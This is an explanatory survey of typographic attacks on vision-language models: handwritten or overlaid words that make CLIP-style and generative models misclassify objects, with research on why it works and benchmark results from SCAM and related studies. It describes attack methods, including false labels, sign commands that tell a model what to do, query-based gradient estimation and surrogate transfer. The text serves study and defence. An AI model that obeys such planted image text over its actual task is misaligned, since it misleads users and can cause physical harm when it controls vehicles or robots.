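# Typographic and other gradient-free physical attacks on vision-language models

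## What is a typographic attack, and what does it require of the attacker?

A typographic attack is text that people can read, which someone places in a scene or an image to make an AI model report or do something wrong. It targets vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together and which people use to sort photographs, answer questions about images and steer machines. The text can be ordinary handwriting with no hidden pattern.

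The name "typographic attack" dates from March 2021, when the AI company OpenAI published a study of its image-recognition model CLIP. The researchers showed CLIP a Granny Smith apple with and without a piece of paper stuck to it bearing the handwritten word "iPod". CLIP classified the labelled apple as an iPod. Goh, Olah and colleagues credit the idea to Alec Radford in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). Radford developed CLIP and first noticed that it was learning to read. Co-author Chelsea Voss then tested whether the attacks were real.

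The effect is easy to reproduce. AutoGluon's *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, a tutorial for an open-source machine-learning library, runs CLIP on OpenAI's two photographs with six possible labels: Granny Smith, iPod, library, pizza, toaster and dough. For the bare apple, CLIP gave "Granny Smith" a probability of 99.85% and "iPod" 0.13%. With the paper in place, "Granny Smith" fell to 2.4% and "iPod" rose to 97.6%. Gizmodo reported in 2021 that CLIP had been more confident of the iPod than of the apple, whereas in the tutorial it was slightly less confident. This difference matters little, because CLIP divides its 100% among the labels the user supplies, and OpenAI built the model in several sizes.

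OpenAI compared the typographic attack with the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that an attacker computes to change a model's output, and noted that the handwritten version needs "no more technology than pen and paper". That is enough to carry out the attack, but finding words that work can take more. How much more depends on the model and on what the attacker can learn about it.

### Two kinds of model

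OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), and many later models follow its design. A CLIP-style model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training uses pairs of images and captions from the internet, 400 million of them in CLIP's case, and adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector is close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of the other captions.

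To classify a photograph, the user supplies candidate labels. The model computes the similarity between the image vector and each label vector, usually the cosine of the angle between them, and chooses the label with the highest similarity. It can convert the similarities into probabilities with a standard formula that gives label k exp(s_k) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all labels j, where s_k is the scaled similarity for label k. The model represents a photograph of an apple with a note on it as a single vector that reflects both the fruit and the word. The word can dominate because many training captions repeat the text visible in the picture, as *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* explains.

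A generative vision-language model also begins with an image encoder, but it answers in sentences instead of comparing the encoder's output with a list of labels. A connecting layer converts that output into a form that a language model can process alongside the user's question, and the language model writes the reply. Developers often take the encoder from a CLIP-style model. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes CLIP-trained encoders as the visual foundation of many modern generative models. In *SCAM*, a set of 1,162 photographs of objects beside misleading handwritten notes, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) report that every version they tested of the open model family LLaVA uses an encoder trained by OpenAI. A weakness in the encoder can therefore affect the larger system, although the language model may correct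 for it.

Researchers test the two kinds of model differently because their outputs differ. For CLIP-style models, Westerhoff and colleagues checked whether the image vector lay closer to the object's name or to the word on the note. They gave generative models the same pair as a multiple-choice question and shuffled the options, in case an option's position affected the answer.

Generative models also widen what the attacker can write. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defences, separates misleading labels that override what a picture shows from image text that redirects a model's behaviour as an instruction. The first kind, a false label, names something the scene does not contain, as "iPod" did. The second, a sign command, tells the model what to do or conclude, for example that it may proceed. A generative model can follow such a command, whereas a CLIP-style model cannot because it only ranks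 labels. Following one has physical consequences when the model's answers control a vehicle or a robot.

### Adversarial examples and gradients

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In the classic case, the alteration is a set of pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Other examples are physical objects, such as a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labeled a rifle from every angle. Whether a handwritten label counts as an adversarial example is disputed. Fort's blog post *Pixels still beat text*, published within days of OpenAI's demonstration, argued that it should not count as a traditional adversarial attack. The practical difference is in how the attacker finds the change. A person can think of the word "iPod" unaided, but computes a gradient to find the right adjustment to each of thousands of pixels.

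A gradient is the direction in which to change an input so that a chosen output rises fastest. Suppose a classifier looks at only two pixels, with brightness a and b between 0 and 1, and its score for "iPod" minus its score for "apple" is 3a − 2b − 1. When both pixels are at 0.5, the difference is −0.5 and the classifier outputs "apple". The gradient is (3, −2), so brightening the first pixel raises the difference by three times the change, and brightening the second lowers it by twice the change. The attacker follows the gradient by changing the pixels in a three-to-two ratio, brightening the first to 0.68 and darkening the second to 0.38. This raises the difference to 0.28, and the output changes to "iPod".

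A real photograph gives the attacker many more numbers to change. A colour image 224 pixels square holds about 150,000, and if each one moves very slightly in the helpful direction, the effects add up while the picture looks the same to a person. The gradient shifts as the image changes, so the attacker recomputes it after each step. An earlier post by Fort, *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, describes the procedure for CLIP. The attacker chooses a target label, calculates how poorly the image matches it, and changes the image to reduce the mismatch. Fort typically needed fewer than 100 steps.

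To compute the gradient exactly, the attacker has to trace each pixel's effect through every layer of the network, which requires the weights, the numbers set by training. An attacker who has the weights works in a white-box setting. One who can at most submit inputs and see outputs works in a black-box setting. Authors apply these terms loosely. Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, call their attacks on CLIP white-box because the model is public. But they laid words over pictures and recorded CLIP's output without using the weights. CLIP classified an apple labelled "bee" as a bee with more than 98% confidence. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* classes the same sort of attack as black-box and says six-year-olds could carry it out. Both labels are defensible, since white-box describes the access the attackers had and black-box describes the access the method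 needs.

An attacker without the target's weights can still use gradients by preparing the attack on a surrogate, an available model that may respond similarly, and hoping that it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer, and they also use the term when an attack made on one image works on another. Transfer can fail. Fort altered the pixels of a sticker reading "deer" to push CLIP towards "automobile", then pasted the sticker onto new pictures. In the examples in Fort's post, CLIP identified what the pictures showed instead of answering "deer" or "automobile".

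### Levels of access

"Black-box" covers everyone from a passer-by with a marker pen to a company that sends a model a million test images, so the table uses a finer scale with six levels. The system prompt, mentioned in the second row, is the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before it receives any image.

| Level | What the attacker has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
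| Scene only | Control over something the camera will see | A guess at the wording, with no feedback before the real attempt |
| Task or system prompt | Knowledge of what the operator asks the model to decide | Text that fits that decision |
| Limited queries | A few chances to show the target an image and see its answer | Dropping ideas that fail |
| Unlimited queries | As many such chances as the attacker likes | A systematic search over words, sizes and positions |
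| Surrogate gradients | The weights of some other model | Exact gradients on that model, and a chance of transfer |
| Target weights | The target's own weights, through open release or theft | Exact gradients on the target, and private trials without limit |

The rows are not strictly ordered. A person can download a public model and compute gradients on it without touching the target, so surrogate gradients may be easier to get than a single query to a guarded system. Having the target's weights does not reveal the operator's system prompt. Access can also be mixed. If a closed product contains a public image encoder, an outsider has that encoder's exact weights but none of the product's other weights.

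An attacker with unlimited queries can estimate gradients without access to the model's internals, provided the target returns scores as well as answers. The attacker changes one pixel slightly and measures how much the score changes, which gives an estimate of one component of the gradient. This takes two extra queries in the two-pixel example but about 150,000 per step for the 224-pixel image, so exact gradients are still attractive to attackers who can get them.

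An attack that uses no gradients can still require access to the model. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* found its attack texts in two ways. In the first, the researchers searched CLIP's individual neurons, the small units inside the network, for ones that reacted strongly to particular strings. They found that "trash" produces the answer "waste container" and that dollar signs produce "piggy bank". This method required seeing inside the model, even though they computed no gradient of the attack. In the second, they found texts such as "pizza" and "rifle" by brute force, trying the category names of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. This method requires no view of the internals, but the attacker must be able to query the model many times.

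Even a one-word attack may take a few trials. Noever and Noever found that a small "bike" label on a photograph of an old car lowered CLIP's certainty without changing its answer, whereas a larger and more specific label did change it. In another test, red letters failed but black ones worked. An attacker who controls only the scene, and has no model of any kind to practise on, cannot know beforehand whether a sign will work.

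### Attack success rate

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of trials in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. The 97.6% for the iPod is instead the probability that CLIP assigned to one label for one photograph, so it doesn't measure how often the attack would work on other objects with other words.

Goh and colleagues then replaced tape and markers with a program that overlaid the same text, at the same eight positions, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that "trash" led the model to answer "waste container" in 95.4% of cases. The word "shark" produced "great white shark" in 62.2%, and dollar signs produced "piggy bank" in 36.4%. The researchers had picked these texts because they looked effective, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse.

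An attack counted as a success only if the attack category became the model's top answer. Photographs that the model had already put in that category before the text was added did not count. Without any attack, the model classified only 74.2% of the photographs correctly, so if every wrong answer had counted as a success, a blank overlay with no effect would have scored 25.8%. Fort's tests had the same problem on a smaller scale, since CLIP misclassified 12.63% of the unaltered pictures.

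Westerhoff and colleagues dealt with this by pairing every attacked photograph with a clean version. In the clean version, the sticky note stayed in place but its writing was painted over in the note's own colour, so any fall in accuracy comes from the word and not from the paper. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA named the object correctly in 98.88% of the clean photographs and 58.00% of the attacked ones, so nearly all of its errors under attack are due to the writing. A 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was correct on 99.48% of the clean photographs and 96.82% of the attacked ones. Its error rate under attack was therefore about 3.2%, but about a sixth of that can be accounted for by the 0.5% error rate it already had on the clean photographs.

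The number of possible answers also affects the attack success rate. In *SCAM*, the model chooses between the object and the attack word, so random guessing would give the attacker a 50% success rate. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, it would give 0.1%. A 40% success rate would therefore be a strong result for the attacker on ImageNet, but less than random guessing would give in the two-way test.

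## Why can a written word override what the picture shows?

CLIP-style models learn to read because words in a picture, like shapes and colours, help them match it to its caption. A clear word can therefore contribute more to the image vector than the object beside it.

### How captions teach an encoder to read

Developers train these models by contrast. At each step the model takes a batch of N images and their N captions, encodes them all, and computes the cosine similarity c_ij between every image i and every caption j. It multiplies the similarities by a scale s. The penalty for image i is then

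−log [ exp(s · c_ii) / Σ_j exp(s · c_ij) ],

which is small only if the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others in the batch. A matching penalty compares each caption with all the images, and training adjusts both encoders to lower the average of the two. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the right caption had to score higher than 32,767 wrong ones.

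Reading the text in an image is often the quickest way to find the right caption. Suppose a batch contains photographs of 200 book covers, each with the book's title in its caption. An encoder can match nearly all the photographs to their captions if its output reflects the printed titles, but not if it detects only that each one shows a book.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often captions repeat the text in an image. They ran a text-detection program over LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images, and found text in 54.6% of the images. In about three-fifths of those, the caption repeated at least one detected word exactly. Across the whole collection, 15% of caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30% when near matches are included to allow for the program's misspellings.

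LAION-2B probably overstates how often web captions repeat the text in their images. Its compilers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.28, and CLIP can already read text in images, so it gives high scores to captions that repeat it. In Conceptual 12M, which was filtered by rules instead of by CLIP, Lin and colleagues found text in 37% of images, and only 6% of caption words repeated it exactly. The filtering also passes CLIP's tendency to match images by their text on to models trained on the data. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, matched pictures of single words to those words more strongly than OpenAI's original, with an average similarity of 0.368 against 0.317.

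These counts show that models could learn to read from their training data. Lin and colleagues tested whether they do by training small CLIP models from scratch on different sets of three million LAION pairs, keeping everything else the same. One model design reached 13.1% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on a random set. When all the images contained text but the captions repeated none of it, accuracy was 13.2%, so text in the pictures did no harm by itself. When every word of every caption also appeared in the picture, accuracy fell to 1.3%. Models trained on such captions learned to match words to pictures of words and hardly learned to recognise objects.

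The researchers also trained a larger model on 107 million pairs after removing every image in which the program detected text. Its similarity score for pictures of words was 0.163, about half of CLIP's, so contrastive training doesn't produce strong reading ability on every dataset. The larger model's ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, against 63.3% for CLIP. But CLIP had almost four times as many training pairs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weaker reading on accuracy.

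Reading the text in a picture helps a model when the text is true. Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter describes a test in which Fort raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100% by adding a handwritten label with the correct class name to each picture in a standard ten-category collection. A false label exploits the same ability, and the model has no separate check on whether the text is true.

### How a small shift becomes a confident answer

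To classify a picture, a CLIP-style model uses the user's labels in place of the captions. It multiplies each cosine similarity by the same scale s, then turns the results into probabilities with the exponential formula known as softmax. The model learns the scale during training, and OpenAI capped it at 100. A scale that large turns small differences in similarity into near certainty. The following example shows the arithmetic with illustrative similarities, a scale of 100, and only two labels.

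| Picture | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "iPod" | Probability of "apple" | Probability of "iPod" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple alone | 0.25 | 0.22 | 95% | 5% |
| Apple with a note reading "iPod" | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

For the apple alone, the similarities differ by 0.03. Multiplying this by 100 gives 3, and e³ is about 20, so the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of "apple". With the note, "iPod" leads by 0.06, and e⁶ is about 403, so the odds are about 400 to 1 in favour of "iPod". The image's similarity to "apple" fell by only 0.02, but the probability of "apple" fell sharply because the similarity to "iPod" rose and the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

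Shifts of this size do occur. When Lin and colleagues painted over the words that a LAION picture shared with its caption, the average similarity between picture and caption under OpenAI's CLIP was 0.299. When they painted over areas chosen without regard to the words, it was 0.334. At a scale of 100, a difference of 0.035 changes the odds between two labels by a factor of about 33. The effect varied a lot between pictures, and some matched their captions better once the text was gone, for instance where a name on a bag had nothing to do with the caption.

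The word also has to be legible to the encoder. When Noever and Noever overlaid "meat loaf" on an empty crossword grid, CLIP classified the image as "meat loaf". When other words filled the background, CLIP classified it as "crossword puzzle" until they made the lettering much larger. The spelling does not always have to match a category exactly, since an apple labelled "beetle" was classified as "bee", the nearest category on the list. But in another test, changing "Granny" to "Grannie" was enough to make the classification depend on the picture instead.

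### Where the word enters the image vector

The "beetle" result suggests that CLIP processes a word's meaning as well as its letters. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found units inside the network, called neurons, that fit this. They studied a version of CLIP built on an older design, the convolutional network. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. OpenAI compared it with the "Halle Berry" neuron that neuroscientists had found in a human brain, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actor and to her written name. Another of CLIP's neurons responded to "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias".

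Such a neuron gives later layers the same signal whether a word or an object activates it. The model's finance neuron responded to both dollar signs and piggy banks, which helps explain why dollar signs could produce the answer "piggy bank". Single neurons are only part of the explanation. CLIP could often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, yet the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that the information was spread across many units.

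Most later CLIP-style models use a vision transformer, which makes the path from text to output easier to trace. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each as a vector called a token. It also adds a summary token, usually called the class token, which starts with no information about the image. In each layer, several attention heads copy information between tokens, and each head has its own weights for how much to copy from each token. After the last layer, the summary token becomes the image vector. Text on a sticky note can therefore affect a CLIP classification only if attention heads copy information about it from the note's patches to the summary token.

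In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for those heads in five OpenCLIP models of different sizes. They overlaid a wrong class name on each picture in a 100-category subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the summary token, one to predict the object and one to predict the overlaid word. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word was nearly absent in the early layers and rose abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifier could name the word with more than 99% accuracy.

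To find what caused the jump, they placed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured the share of the summary token's attention to the patches that went to patches with text. Most heads showed no preference for the text. In the smallest model, a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All of these were in the second half of the network, and the word became easy to recover only after their layers. The highest-scoring head also reacted to text already in the photographs. Among the original photographs that drew unusually strong attention from it, they found watermarks and copyright notices.

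A head may attend to text without affecting the answer, so Hufe and colleagues varied attention in the suspected heads directly. They fixed the share of attention that the summary token paid to itself, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and scaled its attention to the image patches to make up the rest. The more the summary token attended to itself, the less the overlaid word influenced the answer. Because the pictures and the rest of the network stayed the same, this is causal evidence that the attack works through these heads.

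They then removed the heads' contributions to the summary token. Starting with the head that attended most to text, they added a head to the removal list if that improved accuracy under attack, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point. They removed at most 10.1% of any model's heads. In the smallest model, accuracy on pictures with a false word rose from 46.9% to 66.8%, and accuracy on pictures without one rose slightly, from 74.4% to 75.0%. The second-largest model gained the most accuracy under attack, rising from 46.7% to 68.8%, while its accuracy without attack text fell from 83.2% to 82.6%.

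Removing the heads closed 62% to 74% of the gap between attacked and ordinary pictures, depending on the model, so these few heads cause most of the effect and other parts of the model cause the rest. The pattern also held in a CLIP-style model for classifying skin lesions, where false text lowered the accuracy of melanoma detection by up to 22% and removing heads recovered up to 19.3%.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* that the attention score measures where a head takes information from, but not what that information is. They broke down each head's output into a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active for any one picture, and looked at which pictures activated each feature. Some features responded to pictures that looked alike, such as pictures of Siamese cats, while others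 responded to pictures that shared only similar printed text, such as a camera-lens brand name. Many heads consisted overwhelmingly of one kind of feature, though some were mixed. Shifting attention away from the patches in the text heads raised accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and four test sets, and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most about 1%. Choosing heads by attention score and choosing them by feature thus support the same account, in which reading and recognising objects are largely separate inside the encoder and come together in the summary token.

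### How the error reaches generative models

This repair may do less for a generative model, because models such as LLaVA pass the patch tokens to the language model as well as the summary token. Hufe and colleagues warn that the patch tokens can still carry information about text after they have blocked the summary token. The language model also does some of the reading itself. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) examined the attention heads that read text in four generative models and found that the same heads can also describe image regions that contain no text. This overlap could make it harder to remove one ability without damaging the other.

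In an early study of how the error carries over, *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) printed a wrong answer on images and asked multiple-choice questions about objects, colours, quantities and everyday knowledge. LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder comes from CLIP, lost an average of 42.07 percentage points of accuracy. It named the object correctly in 97.8% of the unaltered images and 35.6% of the altered ones.

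The researchers then changed only the question. Asking the model to focus on colours, shapes and composition reduced the average loss to 31.6 points. Asking for a detailed description before the answer reduced it to 19.7, and a second round of description to 18.2. Adding a few words telling the model not to let printed text affect it brought the loss down to 13.9 points, but adding them to the short prompt, without the description, lowered the loss only from 31.6 to 30.1. Description also reduced the loss for two other models, from 32.8 to 11.3 points for LLaVA-1.6 and from 27.1 to 13.0 for InstructBLIP.

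A generative model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on everything it has already written. If it has written that a cat is sitting on a sofa, its final answer can draw on that sentence as well as the image, which gives it more evidence against the printed word. LLaVA-1.5's results fit this explanation. Its accuracy under the most effective prompt rose by about 33 points on the altered images and only about 5 on the unaltered ones, so the prompt mostly helped by countering the attack.

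Cheng and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to a shift in the encoder's attention from the text to the object. They base this on heat maps, which use gradients to estimate how much each image region contributed to an output. When they matched a picture of a cat bearing the word "dog" against different captions, the map highlighted the cat's face if the captions mentioned a cat and the written word if they mentioned a dog. For LLaVA, a more informative prompt moved the highlighted areas towards the object. But the image encoder in CLIP and LLaVA never receives the caption or the question, so its output for a given picture is always the same. The maps must therefore show a change in which parts of that output the rest of the model uses. If a better question can recover the right answer, the encoder's output already contained the information about the object.

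### Is the model merely forced to choose one name?

That last point supports an objection Shah raised in the Alignment Newsletter soon after OpenAI published the iPod example. Shah argued that CLIP might well "know" that the picture showed an apple with a piece of paper saying "iPod". The test required a single category name, and no category covered both. Shah cautioned against saying that CLIP thought it was looking at an iPod. The writer Gwern Branwen went further and said in a comment that these were "attacks" only on the most generous interpretation, pointing to demonstrations in which better-worded labels greatly reduced the effect.

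Cheng and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet pictures with a false word added. They first gave CLIP two captions, one naming the object and one naming the word. When they added captions that described both, such as an image of a cat with the word "dog" written on it, accuracy rose by 30% for a smaller CLIP model and 58% for a larger one. This fits with Hufe and colleagues' results, in which classifiers recovered both the overlaid word and growing information about the object from the summary token. For CLIP, the objection is therefore largely right about what the vector contains, and a wrong label is poor evidence that the encoder failed to detect the object.

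Richer captions are less helpful in practice, because the person writing them has to know the attack word in advance, and someone sorting strangers' photographs does not. Many systems also need a single answer. A program that sorts skin lesions into benign and malignant has no use for a third category, "malignant, with the word 'benign' written beside it". In the original test, the correct answer, "Granny Smith", was on the list, and CLIP ranked it below the attack word.

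The objection also covers some tests of generative models. When Westerhoff and colleagues offered a model the object's name and the word on the note, both described something in the photograph. The objection applies less well to Cheng and colleagues' questions about colour and number, which were also multiple-choice but had one correct answer each. If a picture has "seven" printed on it, that word still doesn't tell you how many cups are on the table. The printed word made wrong answers more likely. With the plain question, LLaVA-1.5 lost 34.4 points on counting and 30.0 on colours. Even with the best prompt, it lost 18.7 points on counting and 20.0 on everyday knowledge.

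Text in an image can also sway a model that is not choosing between two names. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) asked six generative models to rate the visual appeal of 700 street photographs from 0 to 10, after overlaying text that suggested a score. The suggested score accounted for between 18% and 77% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the model. In the most susceptible model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a suggested 8 raised the average rating by 3.37 points compared with the same photographs without text, and a suggested 0 lowered it by 3.99. When asked for a score without reasoning first, this model copied every suggested 2, 4, 6 and 8. It could have given any other score on the scale, so a shortage of options cannot explain the result.

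The models may instead have been obeying the text, since its main version was phrased as an instruction. That would make it a sign command rather than a false label. Shalankin tried other wordings on three of the models, including one that presented the number as a score already given and one that attributed it to another person. The ratings still shifted, generally least when the number was attributed to another person. A bare number had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B, the most resistant of the six models. Obedience may therefore add to the effect in some models, but it cannot account for all of it. Because visual appeal has no correct value, the experiment can measure how far text moves a judgement but not how often it makes one wrong.

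Asking for step-by-step analysis did not remove the number's influence, whereas Cheng and colleagues got large gains from description. The tasks may explain the difference, since a description of a street can contradict a false object name but gives little evidence about whether the street deserves a 4 or an 8. Shalankin also trained simple classifiers on the internal layers of five of the models, which have 33 to 43 layers. By the twelfth layer, the classifiers could recover the suggested number with more than 98% accuracy, while the layers that best predicted the quality score were deeper. The number could therefore influence the rating as it forms. However, these classifiers show only that the information is present. Hufe and colleagues ran this kind of blocking test on CLIP, but nobody has yet blocked the number inside these models to see whether the ratings recover.

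## How much accuracy do models lose to a misleading label, and are newer models safer?

A handwritten sticky note with a misleading word lowers the accuracy of CLIP-style models by 26 percentage points on average. This average covers 99 models tested on SCAM, the largest collection of real photographs made for testing typographic attacks. Some models lost no accuracy, while others answered with the word on the note about two times in three. Later models tend to lose less accuracy to such notes, but they still make many errors when the text fits the question better.

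### The SCAM photographs

For Westerhoff and colleagues' dataset, nine people took 1,162 photographs in homes, shops and streets, using nine different smartphones. Each photograph shows an object beside one sticky note with an unrelated English word on it. The dataset covers 660 object names and 206 attack words, which range from everyday nouns to traffic terms such as "pedestrian". Earlier collections were smaller or less varied. PAINT (Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) has 110 photographs, and RTA-100 (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) has 1,000 but only 100 objects and 100 words.

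Each SCAM photograph has a digital version as well as a clean one. In the digital version, a program writes the same word back onto the blank note in a standard font, matching the colour of the original ink. Most studies of typographic attacks add their text by computer. The digital version lets researchers check whether this is a fair substitute for handwriting.

Westerhoff and colleagues had CLIP-style models choose between the object's name and the attack word. They averaged each option's vector over 32 phrasings, such as "a photo of a clock", so that the result wouldn't depend on one wording. The table gives the accuracy they measured for eight of the 111 models.

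| Model | Kind | Clean note | Handwritten word | Digital word | Points lost to handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L-14 | CLIP-style | 99.14% | 40.14% | 26.61% | 59.0 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B-16 | CLIP-style | 99.22% | 81.40% | 75.45% | 17.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | Generative | 97.50% | 58.43% | 61.45% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | Generative | 98.97% | 84.85% | 85.11% | 14.1 |
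| GPT-4o mini | Generative | 99.40% | 84.68% | 87.09% | 14.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Generative | 99.23% | 88.12% | 87.18% | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Generative | 99.31% | 91.13% | 90.28% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 99.48% | 96.82% | 94.58% | 2.7 |

OpenAI's ViT-L-14 did worse than chance, choosing the written word in about 700 of the 1,162 photographs. The twelve generative models lost about 27 points of accuracy on average, almost the same as the CLIP-style models. Losses among the generative models ranged from 2.7 points for GPT-4o to 58.6 for an eight-billion-parameter model that combines LLaVA with Llama 3.

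The older photo sets, PAINT and RTA-100, give similar results, so the size of the effect is not specific to SCAM's photographs. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 was correct on 40.00% of PAINT and 36.90% of RTA-100, while the SigLIP model in the table was correct on 82.73% and 78.10%.

Digital text did more damage than handwriting to the CLIP-style models, lowering their accuracy by 36 points on average. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital attacks are a reliable stand-in for real ones, but their picture-by-picture counts support this better for CLIP-style models than for generative ones. Among CLIP-style models with more than 90% accuracy on clean pictures, the handwritten note succeeded on an average of 359 photographs, and the digital word also succeeded on 341 of those. For the generative models, handwriting succeeded on 325 photographs, and the digital word also succeeded on only 201 of those.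 Digital tests can estimate the average damage to a generative model, but they predict less reliably whether a particular handwritten sign will work.

### What made a model more or less vulnerable

Training data made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten CLIP-style models that share the ViT-B-16 design but learned from different collections of web images. Accuracy under attack ranged from 68.39% to 91.82%. The amount of training also varied, but seven of the ten trained on the same number of examples, about a billion, and still differed by 20 points. The most accurate of the seven learned from image-caption pairs whose captions overlapped with ImageNet's category names. The least accurate, at 71.15%, learned from pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches. A model trained on the same source without any filter reached 88.72%. All seven were correct on at least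 97.5% of the clean pictures, so differences in general accuracy do not explain the gap under attack. The results fit the evidence from LAION that filtering data with CLIP passes on CLIP's reliance on text.

The handwritten notes changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction for thirteen models, which had trained on the smallest datasets. Westerhoff and colleagues list accuracies without the notes between 73% and 91% for these models, whereas every other CLIP-style model exceeded 94%. The thirteen had most likely learned too little to read the notes, which is not a useful form of robustness. Leaving them out would raise the average accuracy loss from 26 to about 30 points.

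Model design mattered less than data. SigLIP is a CLIP-style model that learns from each image-caption pair separately instead of ranking captions within a batch. Trained on the same captions, SigLIP models averaged 75.80% accuracy under attack and ordinary CLIP models averaged 69.04%. OpenAI's vision transformers averaged 43.63%, and its older convolutional networks averaged 35.76%.

Vision transformers that cut the image into smaller patches were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because smaller patches make handwriting easier to read. The clearest comparison is between ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16, which differ mainly in patch width (32 and 16 pixels). ViT-B-16 did worse under attack when trained on five of the six datasets used for both models. With OpenAI's training data, its accuracy under attack was 39.71%, compared with 60.81% for ViT-B-32. Raising the image resolution had no consistent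 effect, making OpenAI's ViT-L-14 more vulnerable and a SigLIP model slightly less so.

Accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the picture. Part of this could be due to how close the photographers stood or how small the object was, because they didn't vary the note's size while keeping everything else fixed. But Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they added text by computer, which let them control its size.

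### The role of the language model

The size of a CLIP-style model had no noticeable relation to how much accuracy it lost. Among models trained on LAION-2B, one of the smallest, ViT-B-32, was correct on 74.68% of the attacked photographs, and the far larger ViT-bigG-14 was correct on 70.89%.

Generative models with larger language models seemed to be more accurate on attacked photographs. The OpenAI encoder that the LLaVA-1.6 models share was correct on only 33.85% of these photographs on its own. LLaVA reached about 58% with language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 84.85% with 34 billion. Google's Gemma 3 followed a similar pattern, with 58.05% at 4 billion, 52.02% at 12 billion and 81.67% at 27 billion.

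Size alone can't explain the differences in accuracy. In both families, accuracy stayed level or fell between the small and middle versions and rose only with the largest. LLaVA's 34-billion-parameter version also uses a different language model, Yi, so its gain may come from Yi's training as much as from its size. A Llama 3.2 model with 90 billion parameters reached only 71.01% accuracy.

The largest LLaVA model was also the best at reading text in images. It scored 574 on the OCRBench reading test, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 532. Reading well therefore need not make a generative model more vulnerable, since a capable language model can read a note and still answer about the object. The evidence is mixed, however. Westerhoff and colleagues point out that Kimura and colleagues, who in 2024 tested image text meant to replace the user's task, found that models that read better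 were easier to redirect.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested whether replacing the encoder would make LLaVA-1.5 more resistant to misleading labels, and found that it did not. They trained a version of the model with an encoder of similar design that had learned from different data. On its own, the new encoder was correct on 74.76% of the attacked photographs, compared with 33.85% for the original encoder. But with the new encoder, LLaVA's accuracy under attack fell from 54.69% to 45.48%. Its accuracy on clean photographs also fell, from 97.16% to 89.66%, so the new model was weaker in general. The note lowered the new model's accuracy by 44 points, compared with 42 for the original model.

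A more robust encoder gave no protection here, possibly because the written word still reaches LLaVA's language model through the patch tokens, which CLIP-style tests do not measure. However, the experiment used only one small language model and did not tune the training for the new encoder.

### How far the SCAM figures carry

SCAM helps the attacker by always making the attack word one of the two answer options. Someone who sticks a note on an object in the real world can't be sure the word will be an option.

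Other conditions favour the model. The photographers chose words unrelated to the object without trying to find the most effective ones, and each picture has a single note with no supporting text. An attacker who tried many words or used a larger sign would probably reduce accuracy further.

All the words in SCAM are in English, and Westerhoff and colleagues do not know how much the language matters. They asked the generative models a single question in a fixed form, except in one variant that added a warning about typographic attacks, which had almost no effect. SCAM is therefore better suited to comparing models under equal conditions than to predicting how often a sign would fool a deployed system.

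### Are newer models safer?

SCAM gives only a partial answer, because the generative models it tested date from 2024 and 2025. Among these, newer models did not always do better. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o lost 2.7 points of accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, lost 8.2. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, from 2025, did worse than every LLaVA-1.6 model.

*QuISE*, the closest follow-up, reports the accuracy of four other models on SCAM's handwritten notes and on two harder sets of digital attacks, SceneTAP and SELF. In SceneTAP, a planning program chooses text and a position that fit the scene. In SELF, a vision-language model writes the misleading text.

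| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |
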